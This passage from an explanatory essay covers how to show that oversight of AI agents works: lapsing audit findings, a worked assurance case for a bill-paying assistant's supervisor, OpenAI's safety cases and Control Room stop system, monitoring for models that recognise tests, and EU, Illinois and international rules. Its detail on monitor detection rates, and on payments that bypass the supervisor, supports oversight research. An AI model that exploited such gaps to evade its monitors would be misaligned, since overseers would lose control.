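A trial measures one agent with one set of tools and one monitor, and all of these change. A new model makes different mistakes, so the monitor's detection rate on the old model's mistakes no longer applies. A new tool can give the agent a way around the supervisor. An update to the monitor can change what it misses and what it wrongly flags. The results can go out of date even if the firm changes nothing, because fraudsters change their methods.

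In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit of an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true. Slow-changing matters such as governance would be reviewed periodically, with an extra review after a new release or a serious incident. Software would continuously monitor whatever changes fastest.

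Researchers have paid little attention to how long evidence about agents stays valid. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern, assigning 105 to the agent's behaviour and only 14 to validity over time. The count measures the volume of work rather than its quality, and one person screened the papers, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

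Regulators of medical devices have a partial solution. Mirto and colleagues point to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will modify an AI device and test the modification. On a smaller scale, the building firm could decide now to repeat the planted faults whenever it adopts a new model, and to check again that every payment passes through the supervisor whenever it adds a tool. Neither check would require another full trial.

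### An assurance case for the assistant

An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It is useful because it exposes the steps between a test result and the conclusion drawn from it, including any that rest on assumption.

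Suppose the building firm wants to claim that no more than three in 1,000 of the assistant's payments are wrong. A short case, with invented evidence, might look like this:

| | What the firm asserts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The assistant pays bills of up to £2,000, with its present model, tools and monitor | The bank's limit and a record of the versions in use |
| Error rate | The assistant proposes a wrong payment for at most 1% of bills | It got 20 wrong in a test on 3,000 past bills |
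| Coverage | At least 98% of the wrong payments pass through the supervisor | Every month, the owner compares the bank statement with the supervisor's log |
| Independence | The supervisor stops at least 80% of the wrong payments that this assistant proposes | It stopped all 20 in the test, using supplier records that the assistant can't edit |
| Response | A held payment stays in the account until the owner has phoned the supplier | She followed the procedure with several planted invoices |

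If all of this is true, the share of bills that the firm pays wrongly is at most:

0.01 × (1 − 0.98 × 0.80) ≈ 0.0022

That is about two in 1,000, which leaves a small margin. The multiplication is valid because the 80% refers to this assistant's own errors rather than to errors in general. If the supervisor stopped only 34% of them, as in the earlier example of correlated errors, nearly seven payments in 1,000 would be wrong and the claim would fail. If the owner connected her accounting program and a quarter of the wrong payments then bypassed the supervisor, the rate would be four in 1,000 and the claim would also fail.

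The evidence for independence is also weaker than it looks. With 20 successes out of 20, the supervisor's true rate could plausibly be as low as 86%, which still supports the firm's claim of 80%. With 19 out of 20, the lower limit would be about 78%, too low to support that claim. A critic could also accept all the numbers but object that the 3,000 past bills contained no clever fraud. The firm would then have to test some fraudulent invoices or limit its claim to honest ones.

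The case doesn't cover the letters because the owner has no agreed way to count bad ones and no evidence about how many the reviewer would miss. She may still let the assistant write letters, but she can't use this case to justify it.

When Anthropic published sketches of AI safety cases in 2024, it noted that a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. It considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible, and suggested aiming for a clear, checkable argument that ideally puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

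### Safety cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, recommends that developers produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning (training by reward) run on a frontier model (one of the most capable systems). OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

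According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines recommend live monitoring with high recall, alerts that reach a person on call, and an automatic pause before a run does harm. They also recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. Monitoring has to be effective to achieve high recall, and a developer can't claim high recall without measuring it. However, the guidelines cover only training, not the agents that employees and customers use.

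By November, OpenAI required every research job that runs agents to have a link to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). It also describes Control Room, a system that OpenAI uses to halt research jobs. The software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and if Control Room fails, no job gets any output. OpenAI can stop a job within 35 seconds of deciding to, and engineers can verify that figure by stopping jobs and timing them. But the 35 seconds start only after a monitor or a person has recognised the problem, so the safety case needs the most evidence on whether problems are recognised.

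OpenAI collects such evidence. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. But OpenAI was testing its own work when it replayed the July incident through its new monitors, and nobody has published an independent check of the result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The company's own Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but an outsider would still want to see the argument behind them.

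### What laws and pledges require

The EU's AI Act places its oversight duties on high-risk systems. An assistant that pays timber bills would probably not count as one, but an assistant that ranked the firm's job applicants would. The EU postponed these duties through amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

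Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it, including by overriding or stopping it. The word "effectively" implies that oversight should work, but the article doesn't set a detection rate or require a trial. Article 26 requires a human supervisor to be in place. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor how the system operates. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. This comes closest to requiring evidence, and it allows for results going out of date. But the data concern the AI system, and a provider could probably comply without measuring how many errors the overseers catch.

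Illinois has gone further on outside checks. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) requires large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement. The auditor must have expertise in frontier AI safety. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, developers must provide all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted versions of what they publish. The bill also barred payment that depends on the audit's result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which was published before the governor signed it.

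The audit mainly tests whether developers keep their own promises. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they manage catastrophic risks. Skadden says it also assesses internal controls for compliance. The developer writes the framework, although it has to cover topics such as mitigations and the risks of internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). If the developer promises a monitor that catches 90% of planted attacks, the auditor can test whether it does. If the developer promises only to monitor its agents, a monitor that catches very little might pass.

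International guidance also treats the effectiveness of supervision as unsettled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes runtime assurance and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents, but cautions that the evidence behind the principles varies considerably in maturity. It also makes methods of verifying AI oversight a research priority, because developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI.

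The voluntary pledges could produce better evidence than any of these laws. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host outside evaluators, but not to show that supervision works. The value of that promise depends on what the evaluators are allowed to do. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They also argue that auditors should choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, and should examine the whole organisation, because a component that does well in isolation may fail within it. An evaluator with that freedom could plant faults in live traffic, measure the rates that GovAI wants companies to publish, and check whether anyone acts on the alarms.
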